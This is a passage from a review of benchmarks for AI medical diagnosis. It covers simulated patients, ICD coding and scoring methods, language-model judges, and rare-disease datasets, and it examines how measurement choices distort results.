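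The instructions told the graders not to penalise omissions unless they created a contradiction. A report that mentioned no symptoms at all was to receive the full five points for clinical correctness. If it also received five for faithfulness, since it contained nothing false, its overall score would be at least

0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.8

even with the lowest possible marks for the other two criteria. The real reports averaged 4.39 from one grader and 4.17 from the other. The check can detect invented symptoms, but it can't show whether a report left out something important for the diagnosis.

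Wu and colleagues report that the graders differed by less than 0.4 points on average and were within half a point of each other in more than 75% of cases. Their table supports this for correctness, faithfulness and the overall score, but the average difference was 0.62 points for realism and 0.77 for fit with the patient's background, where only 47% of ratings were within half a point. The graders therefore agreed least about whether the reports sounded like real patients, and they had no real patient's account for comparison.

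In another check, Wu and colleagues trained six medical language models on the reports and tested them on both the reports and the original records. The scores were similar. MedAlpaca's top-5 recall, for example, was 79.5% on the reports and 84.3% on the records. They reasonably take this as evidence that the reports are faithful to the records. The small difference also suggests that the reports still contain most of what the clinicians had worked out, whereas a patient's first message should be much less informative than a finished hospital record.

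#### Do the reports reveal the diagnosis?

Some top-5 recall scores are close to perfect. Seven trained models scored 74% to 100% on uterine leiomyoma (a benign growth, or fibroid), and five of them reached at least 98%. The models scored 80% to 100% on thyroid cancer and 95% to 100% on knee osteoarthritis.

People often go into hospital for planned operations on these conditions, so they already know the diagnosis. A truthful first-person account might begin, "I came in to have my fibroids removed." Wu and colleagues told gpt-4o-mini to leave out professional assessments, but a known diagnosis can easily remain as part of the patient's own account. If it did, the models only had to copy it.

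The list of possible answers may also explain this. Each of the seven models has the same score for gynaecology as a whole as for uterine leiomyoma, so uterine leiomyoma seems to be the only gynaecological disease among the 118. If so, heavy periods or pelvic pain would be enough to identify it. Thyroid cancer likewise appears to be the only thyroid disease on the list, so a lump in the neck would be enough to identify it.

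Other results are evidence against widespread leakage. People with HIV usually know they have it, yet the models' top-5 recall for HIV disease ranged from 0% to 69%. For chronic kidney disease, the best recall was 50%. If the reports routinely named known diagnoses, these scores should have been higher.

The paper includes no sample report, so the idea that some reports reveal the diagnosis is still an inference. Researchers could largely settle the question by searching the reports for each disease's name and common synonyms, then scoring the models again without the matches.

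Other researchers took this precaution when they prepared notes from the same hospital. Their dataset, which Chouayfati and colleagues use, covers 2,400 patients who each had one of four abdominal conditions. They excluded every patient whose history named the disease, because this indicated that another hospital had already made the diagnosis. They also removed the conclusions from scan reports.

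### How MTDiag builds a patient

A fixed text can't answer a new question, so testing symptom inquiry requires a patient who can respond. Muzhi's simulated patient can give only three replies. Newer simulated patients use language models, which sound much more natural but can invent symptoms.

MTDiag, the 2026 project by Chouayfati and colleagues, tries to prevent such inventions by separating the facts, the wording and the choice of reply. Each patient starts as a coded record with four parts: the source of the case, the diagnosis, background facts (such as age, medicines and test results), and the opening complaint and symptoms. The tested system never sees the diagnosis. The record includes details of each symptom, such as when it began, where it is and what makes it worse, and distinguishes symptoms that the patient denies from those whose presence is unknown.

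UserLM-8B, a Microsoft model trained to write like a ChatGPT user, then turns each symptom into statements a patient might make, such as "I have been experiencing blurred vision" or "my wife says I seem confused". All of this happens before any conversation starts, so people can review the statements.

During the conversation, a third program, based on Google's medical language model MedGemma, reads the system's question and picks the most suitable statements from the prepared set. It can choose a poor answer but can't add a symptom, so every tested system questions a patient with the same facts. This makes the results easier to compare.

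The patients come from DDXPlus, hospital records and published case reports, which supplied 415 cases. Chouayfati and colleagues selected hospital patients who could plausibly have used a chatbot. They started with 425,087 emergency visits and excluded patients who came by ambulance, rated their pain above 8 out of 10 or needed immediate resuscitation. Further exclusions and a limit of one visit per person left 68,346 patients.

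For patients admitted to hospital, at least one final diagnosis also had to match the emergency doctor's first impression. Chouayfati and colleagues thought it unfair to expect a chatbot to find a disease that the emergency doctor could not yet recognise, but they acknowledge that this requirement may bias the data in the chatbot's favour. It excludes patients whose first presentation misled a doctor, and those patients would have been a particularly useful test of a chatbot's questioning.

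#### Two conversations about a headache

Chouayfati and colleagues illustrate their measures with two conversations about a patient with giant cell arteritis, which can cause permanent blindness if untreated. Both open with the same complaint: "I've had this headache for about three weeks. It won't go away."

The patient has the same symptoms in both conversations. In the first, the system asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain when chewing and changes in vision. The patient confirms these symptoms, and the system makes the correct diagnosis. In the second, the system instead asks about stress, screen time, water intake and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache.

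A simple accuracy score would record one success and one failure. MTDiag's measures also try to identify what went wrong in the second conversation:

- Anchoring means that the system asks only about symptoms of one disease and never explores the alternatives. All its questions concern migraine or tension headache.
- Premature closure means that it gives a diagnosis before collecting enough evidence.
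- The harm measure records a delay in care, because the patient leaves with a mild diagnosis for an urgent disease.

To compute these measures, a program extracts the symptoms from each question and compares them with the known symptoms of each disease. Common symptoms get more weight than rare ones, with suggested weights from 1.0 for a symptom every patient has to 0.1 for a very rare one. Suppose the relevant symptoms have a total weight of 2.0 and the threshold is half of that, 1.0. A system that asks about symptoms with a total weight of 1.5 passes, and one that asks about none of them has closed too early. The threshold is arbitrary because no accepted clinical standard exists, and Chouayfati and colleagues leave tests of different values to later work.

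In a conference poster, Chouayfati and colleagues also define anchoring inconsistently. They praise the first conversation because every question fits giant cell arteritis, but under the broader definition in the paper's appendix, a system that asks only about one disease is anchoring. The main text avoids this contradiction by counting anchoring only when the disease is wrong. On that definition, two systems can question patients in the same narrow way, and only the one that happened to pick the wrong disease counts as anchoring.

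The measure of premature closure is similarly unclear. The second system clearly fails if its questions are compared with the symptoms of the true disease, but its questions about stress and screens look more relevant if the comparison uses the disease the system named. The paper's wording allows both readings in different places, so anyone who uses the measure needs to say which disease it refers to.

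Both conversations are illustrations. Chouayfati and colleagues have not yet published a systematic test of models on MTDiag, so it is still unknown how often real systems anchor or close too early by these measures.

### MedConsultBench and MedDialogRubrics

Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedConsultBench*, used real consultations to build a simulated patient. Their material was 35,792 online sessions from 17 medical departments. A language model broke the dialogues into small facts such as "fever for 3 days", and clinicians reviewed the results. (In their own comparison of benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues give its size as 35,800 and its language as English, but that is the number of source sessions, and the setting is Chinese.)

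The simulated patient uses 100 templates based on the doctors' questions, such as when a symptom began or how severe it is. When a tested system asks a question, the patient finds the closest template and reveals the matching facts, or deflects if no template fits. A good question that these doctors rarely asked can therefore get no useful answer, similar to a "not sure" reply in Muzhi.

For each disease, Qiao and colleagues list up to 12 facts that a doctor needs before making a diagnosis. One score is the share of these facts collected, multiplied by 20 and divided by the number of turns. The original doctors scored 1.785, and the best of 19 models scored 0.81. Much of this gap could be due to speed. For example, a doctor who collected 89% of the facts in ten turns would score 1.78, and a model that collected 81% in twenty would score 0.81. The comparison also favours the doctors because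 their own sessions supplied the templates and helped define the necessary facts.

Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, scored slightly higher than the doctors on the main diagnoses, with an F1 of 0.76 compared with 0.73. Its score fell to 0.52 when Qiao and colleagues also required sound questioning, safe treatment and sensible responses to follow-up requests. So the model often made the correct diagnosis but got something else in the consultation wrong.

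*MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used no patient records, which avoids privacy problems. Language models generated its 5,200 patients from medical encyclopaedias and guidelines. Automatic checks flagged patients with contradictions or missing required symptoms, and Gong and colleagues revised or discarded them. This removes nonsensical cases, but also patients who have a disease without its usual symptoms.

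Their simulated patient answers from a list of facts, and if asked about something that isn't on the list, it gives a plausible reply that doesn't contradict the record. A second program checks each reply and has it corrected if it conflicts with the facts. Gong and colleagues measured how much each control helped:

| Version | Hallucination rate | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 12.9% | 0.689 |
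| Answers tied to the list of facts | 7.6% | 1.000 |
| With correction of errors | 4.9% | 1.000 |

The paper describes the result as "hallucination-free", but an error rate of 4.9% is substantial. If that rate applies to individual replies and errors occur independently, a conversation with 12 replies has a 45% chance of containing at least one error. An invented symptom early on could mislead the tested system, and the benchmark would count the resulting mistake against the system.

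The final version also received perfect scores for human-like language, thinking and behaviour. These scores are hard to interpret without real patients for comparison. Many real patients forget facts and don't always answer the question, so a simulated patient that always remembers and answers may seem to behave perfectly without being realistic.

Four models questioned these patients, and an automatic grader checked their questions against a clinician-reviewed list of expected questions for each case. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, covering about 52% of the list within nine or ten turns. GPT-5 started more slowly but kept improving in longer conversations. These patients were cooperative, and the ranking might be different with patients who misunderstand questions or change their answers.

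### Do simulated patients behave like real ones?

Most checks on these simulated patients test whether their answers are consistent with the stored record. Consistency differs from fidelity because real patients often disagree with their own records. Chouayfati and colleagues cite research showing that patients make errors in understanding questions, remembering events and expressing themselves. A simulated patient can therefore be unrealistic because its answers always match the record.

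Qiao and colleagues acknowledge a "simulator-reality gap". Their program doesn't fully reproduce the mistakes people make because of distress, biased thinking or limited knowledge of health. Chouayfati and colleagues describe MTDiag as physician-validated but give no figures. Its current release has a standard set of statements for each symptom, and they leave producing and checking more varied ones to future work.

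MTDiag can vary a patient's wording, hide facts or add errors, so researchers could use it to imitate forgetful or anxious people. But they would need to know how often real patients forget a tooth extraction or play down chest pain. Otherwise, the errors would be as arbitrary as the symptom combinations in DDXPlus. For example, the opening complaint in MTDiag's DDXPlus cases is a finding that the original generator picked at random. Real patients can also open with the wrong symptom, but they choose it because it hurts, frightens them or isn't too embarrassing to mention.

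The closest evidence so far comes from *SymptomAI*, where Gemini did worse with lay people than on published case reports. Both the speakers and the diseases differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of how patients talk.

Real consultations would allow a more direct test. Researchers could give a simulated patient the facts from a real chat, ask it the doctor's questions, and compare how often the simulated and real patients were vague, left something out, mentioned an unrelated worry or admitted not knowing. In IMCS-21, for example, parents were unsure about roughly 15% of the symptoms that came up in conversation. A simulated parent who is never unsure, or is unsure half the time, would not match the real parents even on this simple measure.

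## Coding symptoms and diagnoses to standard classifications

Codes from a standard classification let researchers merge synonyms such as "loose bowels" and "diarrhoea" and compare diseases across datasets. They also help a program score a diagnosis that a language model has written as free text.

A dataset can code symptoms, diagnoses or both. A simulated patient needs symptom codes, or something similar, to match a question about diarrhoea to the "loose bowels" in its record. Diagnosis codes are used at the end, when a program compares the system's answer with the reference diagnosis.

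### Which datasets have codes

Liu and colleagues linked Muzhi's symptoms to SNOMED CT, but its four diseases are only plain names. The diseases in DDXPlus have ICD-10 codes, but Fansi Tchango and colleagues gave the symptoms and antecedents in-house names, each with a question in French and English.

| Dataset | Symptoms | Diagnoses | "Ontology" entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muzhi | SNOMED CT | plain names | no |
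| DDXPlus | in-house names | ICD-10 | no |
| RareBench (public cases) | HPO | OMIM, Orphanet | yes |
| MIMIC-SR-ICD11 | prose | ICD-11 | yes |

The last column comes from the comparison by Wu and colleagues. They explain that most earlier datasets name diseases without using a standard vocabulary, and that researchers map the names to one only at evaluation time. This is true of Muzhi's diseases, though the "no" doesn't reflect that its symptoms are coded. DDXPlus comes with disease codes, so its "no" makes sense only if the disease names must come from a classification. That requirement is too strict for practical purposes, because anyone can look up the code for each name.

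### From ICD-9 to ICD-11

An ICD-10 code runs from general to specific. In J45.9, the letter J stands for diseases of the respiratory system, J45 is asthma, and the full code is asthma of an unspecified type. J45 belongs to the block J40–J47, which covers long-term diseases of the lower airways.

*Model selection meets clinical semantics* (2025) explains that many countries have their own adaptations of ICD-10. The 2014 edition of the American one, ICD-10-CM, had about 71,900 diagnosis codes, several times as many as the World Health Organization's version.

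This difference matters for MIMIC-SR-ICD11, whose hospital records carry American ICD-9 or ICD-10 codes. Wu and colleagues kept each patient's primary diagnosis. They converted ICD-9 codes to ICD-10 with official American tables and ICD-10 codes to ICD-11 with the World Health Organization's tables, accepting only one-to-one matches at both steps. For the remaining diagnoses, annotators with medical training read the original description and chose the closest ICD-11 entry.

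The paper has no worked example, so this one comes from the classifications themselves. Multiple sclerosis is easy to code because it has the same name in all three versions. Its code is 340 in ICD-9, G35 in ICD-10 and 8A40 in ICD-11.

Heart failure is harder to code. Chronic systolic heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, is 428.22 in ICD-9 and I50.22, "chronic systolic (congestive) heart failure", in the American version of ICD-10. The World Health Organization's ICD-10 has no equivalent code because it divides heart failure only into congestive, left ventricular and unspecified. An annotator therefore has to choose an ICD-11 entry, and two on the dataset's final list seem to fit: "left ventricular failure with reduced ejection fraction", the modern term for systolic failure, and "congestive heart failure".

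The automatic steps resolved only about 10% of the diagnoses. Mismatches between American codes and international tables are a likely reason. The hospital did not use ICD-11, and about 90% of the diagnoses depend on the annotators' judgement, although Wu and colleagues call the dataset "natively aligned" with ICD-11. They do not report how often two annotators chose the same entry.

### The 118 labels

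The annotators were supposed to exclude symptoms and overly broad categories, but the final list of labels includes diarrhoea, constipation, gastrointestinal bleeding and "anaemias or other erythrocyte disorders, unspecified". If a patient's label is "diarrhoea", a system gets credit for repeating the complaint but not for suggesting a plausible cause, such as a viral infection of the gut.

The list also counts "traumatic subdural hemorrhage" and "traumatic subdural haemorrhage" as two of the 118 diseases, although they are American and British spellings of the same bleeding inside the skull. MedFound-8B, one of the trained models, had a top-5 recall of 66.0% for the American spelling and 33.7% for the British one. The two labels belong to different patients, so the spelling may not explain the whole gap.

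Other labels overlap in meaning. Depression appears as "single episode depressive disorder", "recurrent depressive disorder" and "depressive disorders, unspecified". "Cerebral ischaemic stroke" appears alongside "cerebral ischaemic stroke due to embolic occlusion", which is the same disease with a known cause, a clot that has travelled to the brain. The top-5 recall of two models, in per cent, shows the effect of such overlaps:

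| Label | MedAlpaca | MedLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 30.9 | 80.7 |
| Left ventricular failure, reduced ejection fraction | 96.3 | 0.8 |
| Left ventricular failure, preserved ejection fraction | 95.2 | 11.0 |
| Ischaemic stroke | 94.7 | 63.3 |
| Ischaemic stroke due to embolic occlusion | 96.3 | 11.0 |

Both models were trained on the same data, yet their results on heart failure are almost opposite. The scores probably largely reflect which of the overlapping labels each model learned to use more often, since MedLLaMA is unlikely to recognise heart failure only in patients whose label contains the word "congestive".

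A sensible answer can therefore be wrong under the scoring rules. Suppose a 72-year-old woman writes that her right arm suddenly went weak and she couldn't find her words. Her label is the embolic stroke, so the system gets a top-1 score of zero if its first answer is "cerebral ischaemic stroke". But no doctor could be more specific from her message, because finding the source of the clot takes scans and heart monitoring, and the self-reports are supposed to leave out test results.

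The same problem affects heart attacks, where one label depends on an electrocardiogram, and heart failure, where two labels depend on an ultrasound measurement. A longer list of answers helps because the system can include both versions, but each near-duplicate takes the place of a different diagnosis.

### Matching by words or by probability

When a model writes a diagnosis as free text, a program has to match it to one of the 118 labels. Wu and colleagues compare two ways to get a ranked list of labels from a model.

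The simpler method, GenMap, has the model write a short diagnosis, then counts the words that the diagnosis shares with each label. Rare words break ties. If the model writes "heart attack" and the correct label is "acute myocardial infarction", the two have no words in common. But "heart attack" shares one word each with "transient ischaemic attack", "congestive heart failure" and "hypertensive heart disease", so GenMap would rank all three above the correct label.

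GenMap also derives the entire list from one phrase, so the list is not a differential diagnosis. If the model writes "acute pancreatitis", the list continues with chronic pancreatitis and then with labels that share only the word "acute", such as acute appendicitis.

With the other method, LL-Rank, the model doesn't write a diagnosis at all. A program calculates how probable the model finds the wording of each label and ranks the labels by this score:

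S = −L_cond + αL_prior

L_cond is the average negative log-probability of the label's tokens given the patient's report. L_prior is the same average without the report. Averaging per token avoids penalizing labels for being long. The weight α determines how strongly the method discounts labels to which the model assigns high probability for any patient, and Wu and colleagues set it to 1.

Suppose a patient reports sudden breathlessness and a sharp pain in the chest. The probabilities below are invented averages per token, and the logarithms are natural:

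| Label | Probability with report | Probability without | L_cond | L_prior | S if α = 0 | S if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 20% | 10% | 1.61 | 2.30 | −1.61 | 0.69 |
| Pulmonary thromboembolism | 8% | 1% | 2.53 | 4.61 | −2.53 | 2.08 |

With α = 0, pneumonia ranks first because its wording is more probable. With α = 1, the clot in the lung ranks first because the report made its label eight times as probable and pneumonia's only twice as probable.

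In tests on two models, raising α from 0 to 1 roughly doubled the scores, even though doctors would normally be wrong to ignore how common a disease is. The scores may have risen because L_prior mostly measures how familiar a label's wording is to the model, which may have little to do with how often the hospital sees the disease.

The choice of method has a huge effect on recall, shown here in per cent:

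| Model | Top-3, GenMap | Top-3, LL-Rank | Top-10, GenMap | Top-10, LL-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAlpaca | 29.5 | 68.0 | 40.4 | 84.5 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 30.3 | 53.4 | 44.7 | 80.1 |
| MedLLaMA | 27.0 | 49.9 | 43.6 | 75.7 |
| MedGEMMA | 46.3 | 42.6 | 53.7 | 65.4 |

MedAlpaca's top-3 recall rises from 29.52% to 67.99% with the same trained model and patients. The ranking of models also changes, with MedGEMMA first of the seven models in top-3 recall under GenMap but fourth under LL-Rank.

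This also affects the comparison with commercial models. On the smaller set of 1,514 cases, MedAlpaca had a top-3 recall of 67.9% and GPT-5 had 66.1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that small trained models can match or exceed more expensive general ones. But GPT-5 had to write out ten names from the list of labels, while MedAlpaca's score is close to its LL-Rank result on the full test, which suggests it was scored with LL-Rank here too. Under GenMap, MedAlpaca would probably have scored about 30%. Neither MedAlpaca figure shows how often its written diagnosis was medically right, because GenMap misses synonyms and LL-Rank doesn't test what the model would have written.

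### How much detail to require

Scores also depend on how specific a diagnosis has to be. Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, scored the same answers at three levels of detail. They used 1,034 computer-generated cases with 32 different diagnoses and hid about half of each patient's symptoms. Language models diagnosed the patients either immediately or after a separate program had asked up to five questions. These are the results for GPT-5.5, in per cent:

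| Level of detail | Top-1, no questions | Top-1, with questions | Top-5, no questions | Top-5, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad category | 80.9 | 89.0 | 95.6 | 93.6 |
| ICD group | 27.2 | 79.4 | 60.1 | 91.9 |
| Exact name | 1.6 | 62.1 | 2.0 | 90.9 |

GPT-5.5's accuracy, and how much asking questions improves it, both depend on the level at which answers are scored. Without questions, its top-1 accuracy was 81% for the broad category and 2% for the exact name. Questions added 8 points for the broad category and 60 points for the exact name. They lowered the top-5 score for the broad category because the questioning program gave no answer in 3.4% of cases, which count as wrong.

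The exact-name score requires the same words as the reference, ignoring capitals and spacing, so it measures vocabulary as well as diagnosis. A program that answered "viral sinusitis" for every patient would have scored 29%, far more than GPT-5.5 did without questions. The questioning program also gave the language models a list of candidate diagnoses in UMLS terms, so part of the 60-point gain probably comes from those names rather than from the patients' answers.

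Abbasian and colleagues also gave the models the same case 500 times. When Claude Opus 4.8 rephrased the question before answering, it produced 11 differently worded diagnoses for a patient with a viral sore throat, all in the same clinical category.

Partial credit is a compromise between these levels. *H-DDx* maps free-text diagnoses to ICD for this purpose, because ordinary top-k scores treat all errors as equally severe. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Assistant*, give credit according to how much of the ICD-10 code is right. They built Dr. Assistant, a language model that suggests questions and diagnoses to doctors, and tested it on 242 real cases with a simulated patient. If the reference diagnosis is asthma, J45.9, the credit works like this:

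| Match | Example answer | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole code | J45.9, asthma | 1.0 |
| First four characters | J45.901, an American subtype of J45.9 | 0.8 |
| First three characters | J45.0, allergic asthma | 0.6 |
| Same block | J44.9, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.4 |
| Same letter | J18.9, pneumonia | 0.2 |
| None | I26.9, pulmonary embolism | 0 |

Their main score, ICD-Recall, takes the best credit for each reference diagnosis and averages these values:

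ICD-Recall = sum of the best credit for each reference diagnosis / number of reference diagnoses

Suppose a patient has asthma (J45.9) and acid reflux (K21.9), and the system answers allergic asthma (J45.0) and gastritis (K29.7). The best credits for the two diagnoses are 0.6 and 0.4, which average to a score of 0.5, although neither code is exactly right. A system that got one diagnosis exactly right and gave nothing close to the other would also score 0.5. Dr. Assistant averaged 0.507 after five rounds of questions and GPT-5 averaged 0.465, but we can't tell from these averages alone how often either model named the right disease.

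Guo and colleagues prioritise recall because a doctor can rule out a false alarm but may never discover a missed disease. Dr. Assistant scores slightly lower than GPT-5 on precision (0.472 compared with 0.484), which is calculated in the same way from the system's answers.

Similar codes don't always mean similar diseases, since ICD groups some diseases by organ and others by cause. Meningococcal meningitis is A39.0 and unspecified bacterial meningitis is G00.9, so a system that confuses them gets no credit, although both need urgent antibiotics. Angina (I20) and a heart attack (I21) are in the same block, so a system that mistakes a heart attack for angina scores 0.4, even though the error could be fatal.

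### Codes or a language-model judge

A language-model judge can take the consequences of a wrong diagnosis into account. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), which uses real emergency visits for chest pain, a judge scores each answer from one to five. A wrong main diagnosis gets two points if it is medically close and the emergency treatment would be similar, and one point if the treatment would change. An answer that omits a time-critical disease also gets one point.

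Diagnosis codes often lack the detail to distinguish conditions that need different treatment. An aortic dissection, for example, is a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Type A usually needs emergency surgery and type B often doesn't, but both have the code I71.0 in the World Health Organization's ICD-10.

Judges also handle differences in wording better than simple text comparison does. *EarlyDx* (2026) gives the example of "CAD" and "coronary artery disease", which are the same diagnosis but share no words. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ClinBench-HPB*, point out the opposite problem with methods that compare numerical representations of meaning. These methods rate "acute cholecystitis" and "acute cholangitis" as very similar, but the first affects the gallbladder and the second the bile ducts.

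Li and colleagues use two language models to judge whether an answer includes the reference disease. The first is strict and considers features such as the disease's location, cause and duration. If it rejects the answer, the second reviews the rejection and can reverse it. The final result agreed with physicians on 97.5% of 393 diseases in Chinese and 97.7% of 132 in English. Because the second model reviews only rejections, it can't correct answers that the first wrongly accepted.

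Agreement was a little lower in *EarlyDx*, where the judge counts how many of a patient's diagnoses the system found. A manual review matched the judge's count in 94 of 100 cases. A second language model matched it in 89.7% of 6,975 cases and almost never differed by more than one.

Errors of this size are small compared with the 38-point difference between GenMap and LL-Rank for MedAlpaca. They matter more when two systems are only a few points apart, especially if the judge favours the style of one of them. Judges can also give different verdicts on the same answer, so *EarlyDx* uses a fixed model and stores its decisions.

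Scores based on codes are easier to reproduce, because anyone can repeat the calculation once each answer has a code, but assigning the codes is difficult. *MedReaMM* (2026) sends each answer to the World Health Organization's ICD-11 coding service, which looks for the best match. If that fails, a more flexible search follows, and if this also finds nothing, the answer counts as unmatched. The researchers checked and corrected the reference codes by hand, but the models' answers are coded automatically, so a correct diagnosis in unusual words can fail to match.

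Other projects use a language model for this step, so their code-based scores also depend on a model's judgement. Guo and colleagues use one to assign ICD-10 codes. *GuideSkill* (2026) uses one to decide whether two diagnoses belong to the same three-character ICD-10 category. This question is narrower than whether an answer is "correct", so the decisions should be easier to check.

For free-text answers, a judge whose decisions physicians have checked is probably a better main measure than codes, which can serve as a secondary check. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) similarly uses a language-model judge for its main results and a program with fixed rules to score the same answers as an audit. Physicians could then concentrate on the cases where the two methods disagree.

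### What codes cannot repair

Converting records to a newer classification can't add details that were never recorded. For example, ICD-11 has separate codes for relapsing and progressive multiple sclerosis, but G35 in the older American records covers both, so annotators who have only that code and its description can't tell which form a patient had.

Coding rules can also determine which of several correct diagnoses becomes the answer. A patient may arrive with pneumonia, sepsis and acute respiratory failure, all of which are labels in MIMIC-SR-ICD11. Only the primary diagnosis counts, and American rules generally put sepsis first if the patient already had it on admission. A system whose first answer is "pneumonia" is then scored as wrong, even though it identified the infection that caused the sepsis.

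The billing code may also be wrong. Hospital coders work from the notes, so they can misread a correct diagnosis or accurately code a mistaken one. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* reduces the risk from misreading by using the discharge diagnosis as the reference and giving the judge the billing code only as context. That doesn't help if the doctors were mistaken. If they treated a patient for pneumonia who really had a clot in the lung, the pneumonia code can pass through every conversion table without error, and a system that suggests a clot will still be marked wrong. Wu and colleagues report no check of the hospital's codes against the patients' records, so the number of such cases in their dataset is unknown.

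## Rare-disease sets

Rare-disease datasets are the most thoroughly coded diagnosis benchmarks. They record each patient as a list of Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) terms and each disease as an OMIM or Orphanet code. They are also among the least conversational, because the list omits the patient's words and the order in which the findings emerged.

In an invented case, a mother tells a doctor that her son "walks as if he's on a boat" and that his eyes "jiggle". The doctor records ataxia and nystagmus, the HPO terms for unsteady movement and involuntary eye movements. Two years later, a scan shows cysts in the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, and "cerebellar cyst" is added to the list. A program that reads the three terms can't distinguish the two signs the mother noticed at home from the one that required a scan.

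Coding gives everyone the same terms, which makes it much easier to compare a patient with published descriptions and with patients in other countries. Doctors have to make these comparisons because few of them have seen more than a handful of rare diseases. Chen, Wang and colleagues, who created RareBench, count more than 7,000 such diseases, about 80% of them genetic. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (2026), sequencing can turn up hundreds of candidate gene variants, and someone then has to work out which of them fits the patient's findings.

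Hospital databases that use only ICD codes miss many rare diseases because the codes are too coarse. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of Orphanet's codes have no direct ICD equivalent.

### Information content

Some findings narrow the search far more than others. Chen, Wang and colleagues measure this with a quantity called information content:

IC(t) = −log(n(t) / N)

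Here t is an HPO term, and n(t) is the number of diseases that list t or a more specific term. N is the total number of diseases, 9,260 in the knowledge base that Chen, Wang and colleagues assembled from HPO, OMIM, Orphanet and a Chinese compendium.

In Orphanet, Eiz AlDin and colleagues found between 1 and 1,026 diseases per finding. With these two extremes as examples and natural logarithms, the formula gives:

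| Finding | n(t) | Share of diseases | IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common finding | 1,026 | 11.1% | 2.20 |
| Finding unique to one disease | 1 | 0.01% | 9.13 |

The common finding narrows the candidates to about one disease in nine, and the unique finding narrows them to a single disease. A term that applied to every disease would score zero.

The formula counts each disease once, however many people have it, so a disease known from one family has the same weight as one with thousands of patients. It also doesn't account for how often a finding occurs within a disease, so a sign found in 5% of patients has the same weight as one found in all of them.

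Chen, Wang and colleagues use information content to decide which patients resemble each other. They represent each HPO term as a list of numbers and average a patient's terms, weighting each by its information content. For a patient with the two findings in the table, the unique one would get 81% of the weight. They then find the three most similar solved cases and give the language model these cases along with the new patient's.

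On average, this more than doubled the top-1 recall of six models, while three randomly chosen cases raised it by 23%. In a test on 75 hospital patients, GLM3-Turbo, a small Chinese model, went from 21.3% to 72.0%. But those patients had only 16 diseases between them, so the most similar solved case probably often had the same disease, and the model could repeat its diagnosis. The method would help much less with a disease that has no solved case in the collection.

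### The four tasks of RareBench

| Task | Cases | Diseases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract HPO terms from a record | 87 | 34 | Peking Union |
| Screen for one of three diseases | 33 | 3 | Peking Union |
| Tell rare from common diseases | 527 | 77 | Peking Union |
| Diagnose any rare disease | 2,185 | 421 | public sets and Peking Union |

Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing supplied 1,063 of the cases in the main task. The other 1,122 come from four public sets:

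- RAMEDIS has 624 cases of inherited metabolic disease, which researchers submitted to a shared database.
- LIRICAL has 370 cases from published articles.
- HMS has 88 cases from an outpatient clinic at Hannover Medical School in Germany.
- MME has 40 published cases from the Matchmaker Exchange, a network that helps researchers find patients with similar findings.

Chen, Wang and colleagues dropped cases with an uncertain diagnosis or fewer than three findings. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes the patients doctors know least about.

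The third task is the only one to include common diseases. It combines 60 patients with rare diseases and 467 with similar-looking common diseases, and the model picks from a list of all 77 diseases. GPT-4 ranked the right disease first for 46.1% of patients, compared with 32.3% on the main task, which provides no list. These scores date from 2024 and are weak evidence of how current models perform.

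GPT-4 did worst at extracting coded findings from records, with an F1 of 24.5%. An answer counted only if it matched the exact HPO term. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the two steps of the task separately to find the cause. GPT-4 had an F1 of 64.9% at picking out the relevant phrases and 38.7% at converting phrases into HPO terms, so its main difficulty was the HPO vocabulary. Its F1 for the whole task rose to 32.2% when they showed it the 20 closest HPO terms for each of its answers.

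Some of GPT-4's errors would also have mattered to a doctor. It shortened "shortness of breath after walking up three flights of stairs" to "shortness of breath" and overlooked a low potassium reading.

Among the 75 hospital patients, GPT-4 ranked the right disease first for 52.0% when given the findings as HPO terms and for 45.3% when given the text of the record, a difference of five patients. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the terms summarise what matters and leave out irrelevant details. If so, part of the diagnostic work is done before the model receives the list. Judging by its extraction score, GPT-4 probably could not have produced such a list reliably itself.

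The choice of input also affects the comparison with doctors. Fifty specialists from 23 Chinese hospitals read the text of the same records, with four specialists on each case. They were right 40.7% of the time from memory and 44.7% with books and web searches. GPT-4 did as well as the specialists when given the same text, and clearly better only when given the coded list. Its top-10 recall was also much higher, at 80.0% compared with 52.4%, but the doctors' score hardly rose between three answers and ten, which suggests that most of them named only a few diseases.

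### RareArena and the decisive test

RareArena is much larger and uses prose instead of codes. Chen and colleagues built it automatically from case reports in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. It has two tasks. In the screening task, the model has to recognise the disease without the results of the tests that confirm it. In the confirmation task, it gets the complete information. For a man with a rash and weak muscles, the screening version might stop before the muscle biopsy, and the confirmation version would include the biopsy result.

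| Task | Cases | Diseases | GPT-4o, top-1 | GPT-4o, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 49,760 | 4,597 | 33.1% | 56.9% |
| Confirmation | 22,901 | 3,522 | 64.2% | 85.9% |

GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the best of ten models on both tasks. Its top-1 recall was almost twice as high on the task with complete information as on the other. The two tasks contain different numbers of cases and diseases, so this gap only roughly measures how much the decisive tests contribute.

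Two physicians checked the cases for leaked diagnoses, faithfulness to the original report and complexity, and judged their quality high. The screening cases are still based on published reports, which were written with hindsight.

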